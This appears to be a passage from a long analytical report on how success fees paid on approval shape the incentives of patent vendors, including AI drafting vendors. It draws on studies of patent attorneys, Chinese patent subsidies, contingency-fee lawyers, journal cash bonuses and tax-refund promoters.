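Attorneys with high grant rates may just have clients with better inventions. To account for this, De Rassenfosse, Jensen and colleagues (2021), in *Is the patent system a level playing field?*, compared patent applications for the same invention in several countries. A different local firm almost always handles each application. If the Japanese office grants a patent and the American one refuses it, the invention can't be the reason. The offices may differ in strictness, which the researchers adjusted for, and the firms may differ in skill. A firm that repeatedly wins grants for inventions that do worse elsewhere gets a high score for quality.

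They started with 1.26 million applications from 2000 to 2006, covering about 462,000 inventions. Each invention had gone to at least two of the world's five largest patent offices (American, European, Japanese, Korean and Chinese). They randomly split the inventions in half and used one half only to score the firms. Without the split, a successful application would have raised its own firm's score, and the score would then have seemed to predict that success. They kept the inventions in the other half that at least three offices had examined, which left about 100,000 inventions and nearly 280,000 applications.

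Across the five offices, a firm one standard deviation better than average raised the chance of a grant by 7 percentage points. Adjusting for the applicant barely changed this result. That adjustment matters because companies might hire their best attorneys, and fight hardest, in the countries they care about most.

This comparison removes the effect of the invention, so it can't show whether the firm or the invention matters more. To compare the two, de Rassenfosse and colleagues scored each invention by how it had fared at the other offices. The table shows how many percentage points a firm or an invention one standard deviation better than average adds to the chance of a grant.

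| Patent office | Better firm | Better invention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Europe | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| Japan | 3.9 | 7.3 |
| South Korea | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| China | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The firm mattered more than the invention only at the American office, because the invention mattered so little there. The firm's effect was larger in both Europe and Japan. Still, the American effect of 3.6 points is large, given that the office refused only about 7 percent of the applications in the sample.

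Part of the gap could come from poor measurement. An invention's score depends on at most four decisions, while a firm's may depend on thousands, and noise in a score makes its effect look smaller. De Rassenfosse and colleagues checked how much this could matter, using a simpler version of the model in which the American effects were 5.8 points for the firm and 0.7 for the invention. If three-quarters of the variation in the invention score were noise, the effects would be 5.9 and 3.1 points, making the firm's effect about twice the invention's instead of eight times.

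The invention score also assumes that the other patent offices are right, so an American examiner who disagreed with them for good reasons would appear to be ignoring quality. The researchers therefore tried scoring inventions by how many citations a patent on them could be expected to receive, and the firm still mattered about four times as much as the invention.

### Better argument or better explanation

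The firm's influence at the American office was greatest for weak inventions, as one would expect if good firms raise the false approval rate. It was also greater in fast-changing fields, by 2.9 points in software and 1.8 in information and communication technology, but the software estimate falls to 1.8 points and loses statistical significance after adjustment for the applicant. The working paper also concludes that firms matter less in chemistry and electrical engineering, but its estimates for those fields are close to zero.

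These results don't prove that good firms win by persuasion, because the quality score captures anything that helps a firm win grants. A good attorney may describe an invention more clearly, so that the examiner can see what is new about it, which would save good inventions from wrongful rejection. De Rassenfosse and colleagues declined to draw firm conclusions about harm to the public for this reason. Their published version, *Is the Patent System an Even Playing Field?* (*Journal of Industrial Economics*, 2023), is blunter. Its abstract describes an examination system that favours inventors with access to influential attorneys over those with better ideas.

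Good firms might instead win patents by seeking narrower claims, which the next section discusses. The study has some evidence against this. On average, applicants added about 40 words to their first claim during examination, and extra words usually narrow a claim. A firm one standard deviation better added about five fewer words. But a firm might also add fewer words because its claim was already narrow when filed.

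The researchers didn't observe fees, so their results show how much skill can change the outcome, but not what attorneys do when their pay depends on it. Combining their figure with Fearn's prices gives some idea of the incentive. If Fearn refunds $12,000 after a refusal, a 3.6-point rise in its approval rate is worth $432 per application. That wouldn't pay for much extra work by a human attorney on a single file. But an AI vendor can improve its software once and use it on every file, and over 1,000 applications the same gain is worth $432,000.

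The study doesn't show what the better firms do differently, but they probably don't rely on hype. Zhao, Zhang and Peng (2026), in *Unintended Negative Impacts of Promotional Language in Patent Evaluation*, searched 2.7 million American applications from 2010 to 2023 for 135 promotional words, such as "groundbreaking". Among otherwise similar applications, the fifth with the least promotional language had a grant rate 5.5 percentage points higher than the fifth with the most. Yet applications with more promotional language were slightly more novel, and their patents drew more citations. Examiners seem to penalise a style that goes with better inventions, although applicants who avoid hype may also draft more carefully in other ways.

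A vendor might therefore win more patents by deleting adjectives, without improving any invention. That counts as persuasion under the definition used here, even though it makes the document plainer. The right tactic depends on the evaluator. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work on research funding in which more promotional language was associated with up to double the chance of winning a grant.

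### AI on both sides of the desk

AI tools can now tailor an application to its examiner. Since September 2026, attorneys using the AI drafting product Solve Intelligence have had access to more than two decades of data on individual examiners and art units from the analytics company Juristat, according to IPWatchdog's *Juristat and Solve Intelligence Partner to Bring Real USPTO Prosecution Data* (2026). Random assignment stops applicants from choosing a lenient examiner, but their attorneys can still adapt the argument once they know who the examiner is.

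A vendor could also rehearse against a simulated examiner. *PatRe* (2026), a benchmark built from 480 real examination records, has language models write both the examiner's office actions and the applicant's rebuttals. In *The Patent Lottery*, Jang, Zidny and colleagues (2026) had 14 simulated examiners, all running on the same language model, decide 100 real cases that had gone to appeal. Neutral examiners allowed the claims or invited amendments 42 percent of the time, and strict ones 8 percent. Each other trait the researchers varied on its own, such as seniority, changed the rate by at most about 6 percentage points. The examiners disagreed mostly about obviousness.

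The simulation is weak evidence of how human examiners behave. Jang and colleagues instructed the strict examiners to resolve doubts towards rejection, so the instructions themselves made rejection more likely. They report that the real outcome fell within the simulated range in 99 of 100 cases, but almost any outcome would have, because the most lenient type of examiner was favourable 99.5 percent of the time and the strictest 7 percent. A vendor may still find such a simulation useful for spotting arguments that fail with every type of examiner.

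*AutoSpec* (2025) describes a system of AI agents that drafts patent specifications and did better than existing methods in expert evaluations. It suggests extending the system to claims, which could then support reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good outputs. If the reward were an examiner's allowance, the training would have the same weakness as a success fee.

For now, AI drafting may lose some patents that a careful attorney would have won. The USC Stevens Center, which manages the University of Southern California's patents, warns that AI drafts can describe part of the invention as prior art in the background section, and examiners treat that as an admission. Its law firms report that checking and correcting AI drafts uses up the time saved, which contradicts Paximal's estimate. Both the firms and Paximal have a commercial interest in the answer. Applicants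 don't generally have to disclose AI use, so researchers can't simply look up which applications AI drafted and compare their grant rates.

*AI Use at the USPTO*, a law firm's newsletter from 2026, reports that the Office has so far limited its own AI tools to sorting applications before examination and searching for prior art. Examiners most need help with search. An AI tool that quickly found the right earlier patent would lower the false approval rate, and that patent would still count as prior art however skillfully the application was drafted.

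But the Office is also asking more of its examiners. After the backlog of unexamined applications reached about 838,000 in January 2025, the Office cut examiners' training, expanded AI search and required examiners to review more applications, according to GAO's *Patent Backlog Reduction Efforts Pose Risks to Examiner Retention and Examination Quality* (November 2026). By August 2026 the backlog was down to 756,000. In fiscal year 2025, 7.6 percent of examiners left, up from 2.9 percent in 2020. The examiners' union and former officials told GAO that the effort to reduce the backlog could lower the quality of examination.

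The Office's acting commissioner for patents, Barry Schindler, wants to go further and give examiners AI agents. In Graham (2026), *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*, Schindler says this could shorten review to one year, partly because people could talk by phone. Phone calls may clear up misunderstandings faster than letters, but they also give a skilled attorney another chance to persuade. If AI saves examiners less time than they lose to the higher quotas, Frakes and Wasserman's findings suggest that examiners will approve more weak applications.

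## Winning approval by asking for less

A vendor can also win approval without persuading the examiner of anything doubtful, by seeking a patent that is easier to get and worth less. There is no direct evidence yet on whether AI vendors do this, but there is indirect evidence from an American company that refunded customers if no patent was issued, and from Chinese provinces that paid inventors for each patent granted.

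### One claim in three versions

Suppose an inventor has made a pot that lights up when its plant needs water. A vendor who is paid $2,000 on approval could claim it in any of the three ways below. The chances and values are made up.

| Claim | How a competitor avoids it | Chance of allowance | Worth to the inventor if allowed | Expected worth to the inventor | Vendor's expected fee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
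| A plant pot with a moisture sensor and a light that comes on when the soil is dry | Use a sound instead of a light | 40% | $100,000 | $40,000 | $800 |
| The same, with a solar cell in the rim that powers the light | Use a battery | 70% | $30,000 | $21,000 | $1,400 |
| The same, with the solar cell on a hinge that locks at 40 to 45 degrees | Lock the hinge at 50 degrees | 95% | $1,000 | $950 | $1,900 |

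Each added limitation makes a patent claim harder to reject but also narrows what it covers. An earlier document must disclose every element of a claim to show that it isn't new, and a competitor's product must have every element to infringe it. Once the claim requires a solar cell, an old battery-powered pot no longer anticipates it, but competitors can sell battery-powered pots without infringing it. The examiner can still reject the longer claim as obvious, but that takes more work.

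The vendor's expected fee more than doubles from the first version to the third, while the inventor's expected benefit almost disappears. If "good" in the earlier model means valuable to the client, the examiner approves 40 percent of good work and 95 percent of bad work. The difference *g* − *b* is −0.55, so the fee pays the vendor to make its work worse.

A stricter examiner wouldn't fix this. If stricter examination cut the chances of approval to 20 percent for the broadest claim and 90 percent for the narrowest, the vendor would have even more reason to choose the narrowest. Narrowing a claim counts as persuasion under the definition used here, but everything the vendor tells the examiner may be true, and the examiner may be right to allow the claim.

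An application usually contains several claims, some broader than others, so the vendor doesn't have to choose between them until the examiner rejects the broad ones. The vendor can then argue, which takes time and may fail, or give those claims up. Giving them up is often right, since a claim that covers something old is likely to fail in court anyway. But a vendor paid on approval will give them up sooner than the inventor would want.

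### American Inventors Corporation

American Inventors Corporation (AIC), of Westfield, Massachusetts, sold patenting and marketing services to individual inventors. In October 1995 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused it of running a deceptive scheme for 20 years. According to the complaint, AIC and its successor company charged $250 to $495 to evaluate an idea, then $5,490 to $11,990 to patent the invention and promote it to industry.

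The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, described how the sale worked in *Bender v. Dudas* (2007). Former employees and clients said that AIC told each inventor the idea was great, ran a patent search and gave a sales presentation. The inventor signed a standard contract and paid a flat fee, sometimes plus a share of future royalties. AIC promised to hire a patent attorney and guaranteed a full refund of the flat fee if it didn't obtain a patent.

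The contract did not specify the type of patent. A utility patent protects how an invention works, while a design patent protects only how it looks. Former employees and clients said AIC routinely hid the difference.

AIC sent the inventors' descriptions to a patent attorney, Leon Gilden, who drafted a design application in every case, even though some inventors had described useful features they wanted to protect. *In the Matter of S. Michael Bender*, a USPTO disciplinary decision, describes one client who had invented an automatic pill crusher to make it easier to give medicine to infirm patients. A design patent on that machine would leave competitors free to copy the mechanism in a different-looking case.

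The drawings also included decoration that the inventors had not created, such as a pattern of leaves in one case. The Federal Circuit reports an allegation that Gilden employed draftsmen to add the decoration, while according to a USPTO decision (2007), AIC added it. The alleged purpose was to make a patent easier to obtain so that AIC wouldn't have to pay refunds.

The decoration misled the examiner because the application presented it as the inventor's own work. Choosing a design patent did not require deceiving the examiner. An examiner who allows a design patent for a new-looking pill crusher has made the right decision about what the applicant asked for, but the inventor is misled into thinking that the patent covers the machine.

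The Office began disciplinary action against Gilden in the early 1990s and asked each applicant whether they had invented the patterns and whether they had meant to apply for a design patent. Gilden settled and accepted a five-month suspension. In 1993 AIC hired another attorney, S. Michael Bender, to take over more than 1,000 of the applications. It agreed to pay him up to $15,000 every two weeks to cover his fees and the costs of the work, or at most $390 per application per year. If the Office had refused all of those applications, AIC would have owed at least $5.5 million in refunds at the prices in the FTC's complaint.

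Bender sent the inventors nearly identical letters with a brief explanation of the two kinds of patent. Some of their answers to the Office showed that they had wanted utility patents or hadn't known the difference. He had the decoration removed but went on pursuing design patents. The inventor of the pill crusher first heard from him in April 1994, but he didn't tell her she could file a utility application until more than four years later.

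Bender argued that he had carried out contracts that the inventors had signed voluntarily. He had also won an appeal in 1998 that let one inventor remove the decoration without losing the original filing date. The Office still excluded him from practice, and the Federal Circuit upheld the decision in 2007. The court called his explanatory letter a "hollow and formalistic gesture" because it contained no advice about any particular invention. It held that any reputable attorney would have seen that the mass filing of design applications was "driven in large measure if not entirely by AIC's money-back guarantee", and would have told the clients so.

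The inventors earned very little. The FTC alleged that perhaps 13 customers had made any money from AIC's services in 20 years. The FTC also reported that in November 1995 a federal judge ordered the companies to tell new customers that less than 1 percent of clients in the previous three years had obtained a licensing agreement, and that none had received more than they paid. The order was a preliminary injunction, issued before any trial. The low earnings don't show how much the type of patent mattered, because most inventions by individuals never sell and AIC accepted nearly every invention it was offered.

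The refund guarantee may not have been AIC's only motive either. According to the FTC, AIC had stopped offering it about two years before the complaint, yet the complaint still describes the firm as seeking only design patents in many instances. It also alleges that AIC hid rejections of utility applications from customers and obtained design patents instead. Because AIC deceived its customers in several ways, its conduct isn't a good guide to how often an honest vendor would ask for less to win approval. But the case shows that a refund guarantee can leave the client with almost no protection, even if the vendor keeps to its terms.

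### Rewards for granted patents in China

Patent subsidies in Chinese provinces came closer to an experiment. Shanghai began subsidising patents in 1999, and by 2007 almost every province did. Some paid the fee for filing an application or having it examined, whatever the result. Others paid a reward only if the patent office granted the patent, from 500 yuan in Hebei to 15,000 yuan in Tibet. Official fees and a patent attorney typically cost about 7,900 yuan in total through the first renewal.

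These rewards went to the applicant, who also owned the patent and so gave up some protection by narrowing a claim to collect a reward. A vendor gives up nothing by doing so, so one would expect it to respond more strongly to the same reward.

Dang and Motohashi (2015), in *Patent statistics*, estimated that the programmes raised the number of patents by more than 30 percent. To find out how each kind of subsidy affected quality, they examined about 60,000 applications that some 12,200 businesses filed between 1998 and 2008. They left out the 12 largest applicants, including Huawei and ZTE, because those companies' patents might have dominated the results. The table converts their estimates into the effect on an application that would otherwise have had a 50 percent chance of being granted within four years.

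| Subsidy | Chance of a grant |
| --- | --- |
| None | 50% |
| Full filing fee | 38% |
| Full examination fee | 53% |
| Reward of at least 2,000 yuan on grant | 59% |

Filing subsidies make it cheaper to apply for a patent on a doubtful invention. Applicants in China may later drop the application, because they have three years to decide whether to request an examination. A reward paid on grant encourages them to request one. The reward also seems to help during the examination, since it still raised the chance of allowance after Dang and Motohashi adjusted for which applications were examined.

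They then tested whether applicants were winning these grants by claiming less. They measured breadth by counting the nouns in a patent's main independent claim, which is a claim that doesn't refer to another. More nouns should mean a narrower claim, because each one tends to add a requirement. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so they used software to separate the words and pick out the nouns.

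Counting nouns is a crude way to measure a claim's breadth. "A metal, plastic or ceramic pot" has more nouns than "a ceramic pot" but covers more pots, while changing "a hinge" to "a titanium hinge" adds one noun and might exclude nearly every competitor. Claims for methods also follow different drafting conventions from claims for devices, a difference Dang and Motohashi adjusted for. They cite an earlier description of claim length as a rough proxy that needs a large sample. Still, in their sample, doubling the number of nouns went with a rise in the chance of a grant from 50 percent to about 57 percent.

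Larger rewards on grant went with slightly narrower claims. The claims had about 2 percent more nouns, which is less than one extra noun in a claim with 40 nouns, and the estimate is only weakly significant. In a working paper with the same title, Dang and Motohashi (2013) used a much larger sample of about 580,000 applications, including those from universities and individuals, and found a highly significant increase of about 5 percent.

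Even a 5 percent narrowing is far too small to explain the higher grant rate. By Dang and Motohashi's estimates, it would raise the chance of a grant by less than half a percentage point, and a 2 percent narrowing would raise it by about 0.2 points. The reward raised it by about nine points. Most of the increase must have come from something else, such as more requests for examination or better answers to examiners, or from narrowing that a count of nouns doesn't detect.

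The results by type of business also fit the theory poorly. Rewards clearly raised the grant rate only among privately owned Chinese firms, whose claims didn't become significantly narrower. Claims clearly narrowed among foreign-funded firms, but their grant rate didn't rise significantly. If firms were narrowing their claims to win grants, both effects should appear in the same group. Dang and Motohashi also adjusted separately for only five leading regions, so other differences between provinces could explain some of their results.

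One result in the working paper fits the theory better. For universities and individuals, but not businesses, narrow claims helped more in winning a grant where there were rewards. Dang and Motohashi suggest that businesses are reluctant to give up breadth because they need broad patents to protect their products from imitation. A patent vendor has no product to protect, so in this respect it is more like the universities and individuals.

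Lin, Wu and Wu (2021), in *Could government lead the way?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the subsidies. They used data from 1995 to 2010 to compare provinces before and after each introduced its programme. They found higher "technological quality", measured by how often later patents cited a province's patents and by the number of claims and inventors. They found no significant effect on "economic quality", measured by how often applicants withdrew applications and how often owners kept patents in force for at least five years.

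Their measures of technological quality are provincial totals, though, so they rise whenever the number of patents rises. Ten years after a programme began, it had produced an estimated 49 percent more applications, 58 percent more grants and 60 percent more citations. That is about 7 percent more citations per application and only 1 percent more per granted patent. These results are stronger evidence that average quality didn't collapse than that it improved.

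Both studies could be right. Citations reflect how useful an invention was to later inventors, while the breadth of a claim determines how much of the invention the owner can keep to itself. An important invention with a narrow patent can still receive many citations. A patent can also have more claims, which Lin and colleagues count as higher quality, even if each claim is narrower.

The studies also concern different payments. Lin and colleagues mostly estimate the effect of having any subsidy programme, and most programmes reimbursed fees. When they looked at payments contingent on a grant, they found no significant effect on any of their measures, including the number of grants. These estimates are too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect in either direction, so they don't clearly contradict Dang and Motohashi. The subsidies associated with higher totals were those aimed at firms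 with a strong record of innovation. The benefits also depended on growth in the number of experienced applicants, meaning those who had also filed the previous year.

The renewal figures are the best evidence against a serious decline. An owner has to pay a rising annual fee to keep a patent, so if the programmes had mostly produced worthless patents, more owners would probably have let them lapse. But some provinces helped pay those fees, so renewal is a less reliable sign of value.

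There is some evidence that quality declined among patents that are easier to get. Chinese design patents and utility models, a simpler kind of patent for inventions, don't go through a full examination. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research by Long and Wang, which found that promotion policies were linked to lower quality in these patents but not in fully examined ones.

Another Chinese programme, InnoCom, chose which firms to subsidise partly by counting their patents and other intellectual property rights. A firm with six or more got the top grade, however little those rights were worth. *Bureaucratic Bean Counting and Patent Subsidies* argues that firms therefore wanted to reach six but cared less about the value of each. Six narrow patents would earn a better grade than one broad patent.

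### Putting scope into the contract

A contract that pays for "a patent" lets the vendor decide how much the patent should cover. Under Fearn's summer 2026 terms, its refund does not depend on what the patent covers, and neither does PatentYogi's. There is no evidence that either company has taken advantage of this, and Fearn charges for each response, which gives it some reason to keep arguing for broader claims.

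Naming the type of patent in the contract is an obvious first step. If AIC had promised a utility patent, a design patent would not have released it from the refund. But a vendor could satisfy that contract with a utility patent on the hinge that locks at 40 to 45 degrees, so the contract also has to address the patent's scope.

The contract could instead tie the fee to the value of the allowed claim. In the plant pot example, a fee of 5 percent would be $5,000 for the broadest claim, $1,500 for the middle one and $50 for the narrowest. Allowing for the chance of rejection, the vendor would expect $2,000, $1,050 and about $48 respectively, so it would prefer the broadest claim, as the inventor does. The client would expect to pay $2,000, close to the $1,900 it expected to pay under the original contract, where the vendor chose the narrowest claim.

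Nobody knows the value of a patent that precisely in advance. Fees are easier to set when approval comes with a sum of money, since a percentage fee like Plinth's shrinks with the grant. For a patent, the client could instead list the products the claim has to cover, including versions a competitor might make. The inventor of the plant pot might agree to pay the full fee if an allowed claim covers both solar and battery-powered pots, a smaller fee if it covers only solar ones, and nothing if it covers only one kind of hinge. Without the smaller fee, the vendor would have no reason to accept a useful compromise when the examiner has good grounds for rejecting the broad claim.

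A list of products is also harder to game than a limit on claim length, which a vendor could meet by using fewer but more restrictive words. The examiner doesn't judge whether the claim covers each product, so a patent attorney whom the vendor doesn't pay would have to do that.

The contract could also require the client's consent before the vendor narrows a claim. This helps only if the client understands what they are giving up, which Bender's clients may not have, despite a letter explaining the two kinds of patent. A useful notice would name a product that the narrower claim would no longer cover and disclose that the vendor gets paid if the client agrees.

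## Which cases are taken and how often they are tried

A vendor paid on approval also chooses which jobs to accept and whether to resubmit work after a rejection. It does best to be selective when each attempt is expensive, and to accept nearly every job and keep trying when attempts are cheap. Studies of lawsuits, scientific journals and tax refunds contain examples of both, but they are about people, not AI vendors.

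### The break-even chance

Let *F* be the success fee, *c* the cost of an attempt and *A* the chance of approval. The vendor expects to earn *A* × *F*, so the job is worth taking if

*A* > *c*/*F*

If a vendor is paid $2,000 only when a case passes, and each case costs it $1,000, it refuses any case with less than a 50 percent chance of passing. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the vendor takes any case with more than a 5 percent chance.

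In the earlier example, the evaluator approved 90 percent of good work and 30 percent of bad work. Every case therefore has at least a 30 percent chance of approval, so the vendor can expect at least $600 from it, which is 30 percent of the fee. A vendor with costs below $600, such as $100, would accept even an application that it knew to be bad.

Suppose 1,000 inventors approach this vendor, and the probability that their work is good is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent.

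| Cost of an attempt | Inventors accepted | Good work approved | Bad work approved | Good share of approved work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | 667 | 400 | 67 | 86% |
| $100 | 1,000 | 450 | 150 | 75% |

Cheaper attempts add 50 approvals of good inventions and 83 of bad ones. The 50 are a benefit because the expensive vendor would have turned those people away as unlikely to succeed.

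Inventors also have little reason to hold back. An inventor who suspects the invention is not new can save a flat fee by not applying, but loses nothing by trying under a success fee. That leaves only the vendor to screen out weak cases before they reach the evaluator, and at $100 an attempt the vendor has no reason to do so.

### Trying again after a rejection

If the evaluator judges each attempt independently, the probability that bad work is approved at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *b*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *b* is the false approval rate. The last column below assumes half of the work is good.

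| Attempts allowed | Good work approved | Bad work approved | Good share of approved work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 2 | 99% | 51% | 66% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 66% | 60% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 97% | 51% |

On a second attempt, the evaluator approves most of the good work it wrongly rejected on the first. Nearly all the extra approvals from later attempts go to bad work, and by the tenth attempt approval is almost no evidence of quality.

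A rejection should make the vendor less confident in the work. If half of its work is good, a single rejection lowers the probability that a given piece is good from 50 to 12.5 percent. The next attempt then has a 37.5 percent chance of success and an expected fee of $750. A vendor that pays $1,000 per attempt gives up. A vendor that pays $100 keeps trying however many rejections it gets, because even work that is certainly bad has an expected fee of $600 per attempt.

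The arithmetic depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If 30 percent of bad applications fool every examiner and the rest fool none, trying again achieves nothing. Repetition helps when the result depends on who reads the file or how much time they have that day. Patents probably fall between these cases, since the same examiner usually reads the response and remembers the objection. The vendor also learns from a rejection what was wrong, and may then fix a real fault. Examiners initially reject almost all patent applications, so a rule against second attempts would block a lot of good ones.

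The share of approved work that is good also depends on whether the vendor resubmits the same piece or makes a new one. If every attempt is a fresh draft with the same chance of being good, that share stays at 75 percent however many attempts there are. But it changes with the model that writes the drafts. The vendor in Velasevic and colleagues' example preferred a cheap model with a 50 percent pass rate to a stronger one with 61 percent. With the evaluator in this example, 75 percent of approved work from the cheaper model would be good, against 82 percent from the stronger one, so the client would wait longer and get worse work.

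Fearn charges for each response to the examiner, so the client pays for repeat attempts. This gives the client a reason to stop and Fearn a reason to continue, particularly if Fearn owes a refund on a final refusal.

### Lawyers who turn clients away

Nearly every personal injury lawyer in the United States works for a contingency fee, usually 33 to 40 percent of the money recovered, according to Stanford Law School's *Are Contingency Fees Competitive?* A case can take months of unpaid work, so the selection rule predicts that these lawyers will be choosy about which cases they take.

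Kritzer's *Seven Dogged Myths Concerning Contingency Fees* reports a 1995 survey of Wisconsin lawyers. About 70,000 potential clients had contacted them in a year, and they had accepted 34 percent. The average lawyer accepted 49 percent, but those with more than 1,000 contacts a year accepted just 8 percent. One firm that advertised on television got ten or more calls a day while the advertisements ran and was happy if a week of calls produced two or three cases. In a later survey of Texas lawyers that Kritzer cites, about a quarter of calls led to an agreement.

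The Wisconsin lawyers attributed 47 percent of their refusals to doubts about the other side's liability, 17 percent to damages that were too small, and 13 percent to both. Refusing a case because liability is doubtful spares the courts a weak claim, but the size of the damages has nothing to do with a case's merits. The lawyer's fee is a share of the award, so a small award makes *F* small and raises the break-even chance.

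This can shut out people with good claims. Shepherd (2014) surveyed lawyers across the country about medical malpractice, where cases are expensive to bring. Over 75 percent said they reject more than 90 percent of the cases they screen, and most set a minimum value for the cases they would consider. At the usual rates, a lawyer would earn at most $12,000 from a patient's strong $30,000 claim, which may not cover the expert witnesses. If AI made such a case cheap to prepare, that patient might find a lawyer to take it.

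Lawyers paid by the hour also turn people away, so refusals alone don't show that the success fee causes the screening. Helland and Tabarrok (2003), in *Contingency Fees, Settlement Delay, and Low-Quality Litigation*, therefore used 1992 data to compare American states that restricted contingency fees with states that didn't. They also compared Florida malpractice claims from before and after a law limited these fees. They concluded that hourly fees encourage low-quality suits and delay settlement.

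Tabarrok's *Give the Lawyer his Cut* (Marginal Revolution, 2005) reports that plaintiffs dropped 18 percent of cases before trial without a settlement in states that limited contingency fees, compared with 5 percent in states where lawyers could take their usual third. Tabarrok's explanation is that contingency lawyers had already turned away the junk cases. Malpractice cases also took 22 percent longer to settle in the states with limits, and in Florida they took 13 percent longer in the 300 days after the 1985 limit.

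Critics doubted that restricting contingency fees moves lawyers to hourly ones. In Marginal Revolution's *More on Contingent Fees* (2005), Tabarrok replies that the restriction is like banning tips for waiters, which would obviously raise their wages, and adds that the rise in dropped cases is an empirical finding whatever the explanation. That is true, but the explanation matters here because more cases could be dropped even if they were no worse to begin with. Clients who pay by the hour might drop a decent case because they have run out of money. Lawyers who still work on contingency, but for a smaller percentage, might give up halfway through a case that would have been worth finishing for a third of the award.

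A later study, *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Helland, Klerman and colleagues, 2017), gives the screening theory modest support. It used the closing statements that contingency lawyers there have to file with the courts. From 2004 to 2013, 84 percent of cases settled. Judges ended very few by ruling for one side without a trial, so few were hopeless enough to be thrown out. But defendants sometimes settle weak claims to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, so a settlement isn't proof of merit.

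The theoretical argument for screening goes back to a 1993 paper by Dana and Spier, which *Why Plaintiffs' Attorneys Use Contingent and Defense Attorneys Fixed Fee Contracts* (Emons and Fluet, 2013) summarises and extends. The lawyer can tell how strong a case is, but the client can't. A lawyer on a fixed fee will take any case, while a lawyer who shares the award pursues only cases worth the work, which is what an informed client would want.

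Emons and Fluet add the defendant. Scaled up to dollars, their example has claims worth up to $600,000, each of which costs the plaintiff's lawyer $100,000 to bring. The plaintiff wins two-thirds of the time if nobody defends the claim and one-third of the time if somebody does. When defendants fight only the claims above $300,000, the plaintiff's lawyer accepts everything worth $150,000 or more. When the defendants' lawyer works for a flat fee, and so fights every claim, the plaintiff's lawyer accepts nothing below $300,000. The prospect of opposition gets rid of half the range before anyone files a suit. (A "strong" case in this model is one with a large award, so the cases that disappear are small and not necessarily undeserving.)

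A patent applicant faces no such opponent during examination, only an examiner with limited time.

Theorists disagree about whether contingency fees reduce litigation. *Expertise, Contingent Fees, and Excessive Litigation* (Emons) assumes that some cases need more work than others and that only the lawyer knows which. Under those assumptions, contingency fees generally produce too much litigation, while an hourly fee produces the right amount. In 2004 the Congressional Budget Office, quoted in Dwyer (2006), worried that lawyers would take many cases they were unlikely to win and use the occasional large fee to pay for the rest.

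The selection rule allows for both kinds of lawyer. If a case costs $50,000 and might earn a fee of $100,000, it needs an even chance of winning. If it might earn $3 million, a 2 percent chance is enough. The minimum chance is the ratio of cost to fee, and AI lowers the cost.

Success fees also tend to attract the clients who most need screening. In Rubinfeld and Scotchmer's model, clients who know their case is strong prefer to pay a high fixed fee and keep most of the award, while clients with a weak case prefer a low fixed fee and a high percentage. An AI vendor that advertises "no win, no fee" should therefore expect more than its share of weak cases. Human lawyers deal with this by refusing most callers, but a vendor that breaks even at a 5 percent chance of success can accept them all.

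### Cash for papers in *Science*

A scientist who has already written a paper loses little except time by sending it to the journal *Science*. The journal accepts few papers and will probably reject this one, but the scientist can then send it to another journal.

During the 2000s, China, South Korea and Turkey began paying researchers cash for papers in leading journals. South Korea's science ministry paid 3 million won, about $3,000, for a paper in a journal such as *Science*. In China the bonus could be half a year's salary or more. *Publish or impoverish* (2017), an investigation of these payments at Chinese universities, found rewards from $30 to $165,000 per paper.

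For *Changing Incentives to Publish* (2011), Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan obtained *Science*'s own records for 2000 to 2009. Authors submitted 110,870 articles in that period, and the journal accepted 7.3 percent. The researchers compared 30 countries before and after 11 of them introduced some new reward for publishing. They adjusted for each country's research spending, lasting differences between countries and trends common to all of them.

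| New reward | Countries | Change in submissions | Change in papers published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash to the author | China, South Korea, Turkey | +46% | −2% (not significant) |
| Funding for the institution | Six, including Australia and Italy | +24% | +21% (not significant) |
| Promotion or salary | Germany, Spain | +12% | +34% |

One would expect this if the bonus led people to submit papers they would otherwise have sent elsewhere. At the average acceptance rate, a $3,000 bonus was worth about $220 per submission, which may well be enough to justify submitting a paper that is unlikely to be accepted.

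Franzoni and colleagues found that submissions rose after cash bonuses, and this result held in every version of their analysis. The usual summary adds that cash didn't increase publications, but the evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. Only three countries paid cash, and the margin of error for publications runs from a fall of almost half to a rise of more than three-quarters. The acceptance rate fell by about a third after cash bonuses, but the drop was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for international collaboration and the nationality of the journal's editors. They say they can't test for causation, and they had no data on individuals, so they couldn't tell whether more people were submitting or the same people were submitting more often.

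*Science* published around 800 papers a year throughout, so it couldn't have accepted all the extra submissions, however good they were. Patent examiners have no fixed number of patents to grant, so a similar increase in applications could produce many more approvals, good and bad.

The better result for promotions and salaries comes from only two countries, Germany and Spain. It may be because a promotion committee looks at a whole record, so a scientist gains more from improving the work than from one lucky acceptance. The two countries may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to how they paid scientists.

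Rejected papers take up other people's time even when the evaluator gets every decision right. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are Cash Bonuses the Right Incentive for Science Authors?* (2011) points out that editors and reviewers work on each one before the author sends it to the next journal down, where others do the same. The scientist who collects the bonus pays for none of that time.

### Tax refunds claimed for a share

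The US Employee Retention Credit shows what happens when claims are easy to make, claimants lose nothing if rejected, and checking is limited. Congress created the credit in March 2020 to encourage employers to keep paying their staff during the pandemic. An employer qualified if a government order had suspended its business or its income had fallen far enough. Employers could claim in later years by amending old tax returns, and an industry grew up to help them, often for a share of the refund.

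By June 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had processed nearly 5 million claims for the Employee Retention Credit, which had given employers about $283 billion, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Relief* (2026). That total was more than triple the estimate made when Congress extended the programme in 2021, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Closes Out $283 Billion in Employee Retention Credit Claims* (2026). About 83 percent of the refunds went out in 2022 or later, well after unemployment had returned to normal. GAO attributes the improper claims to several causes, including marketing companies that talked confused employers into filing in order to take a share of the money.

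The payout is roughly $57,000 per claim. A promoter who took 20 percent of that would earn about $11,000. If the paperwork cost $500, a claim would be worth filing even with a chance of success below 5 percent.

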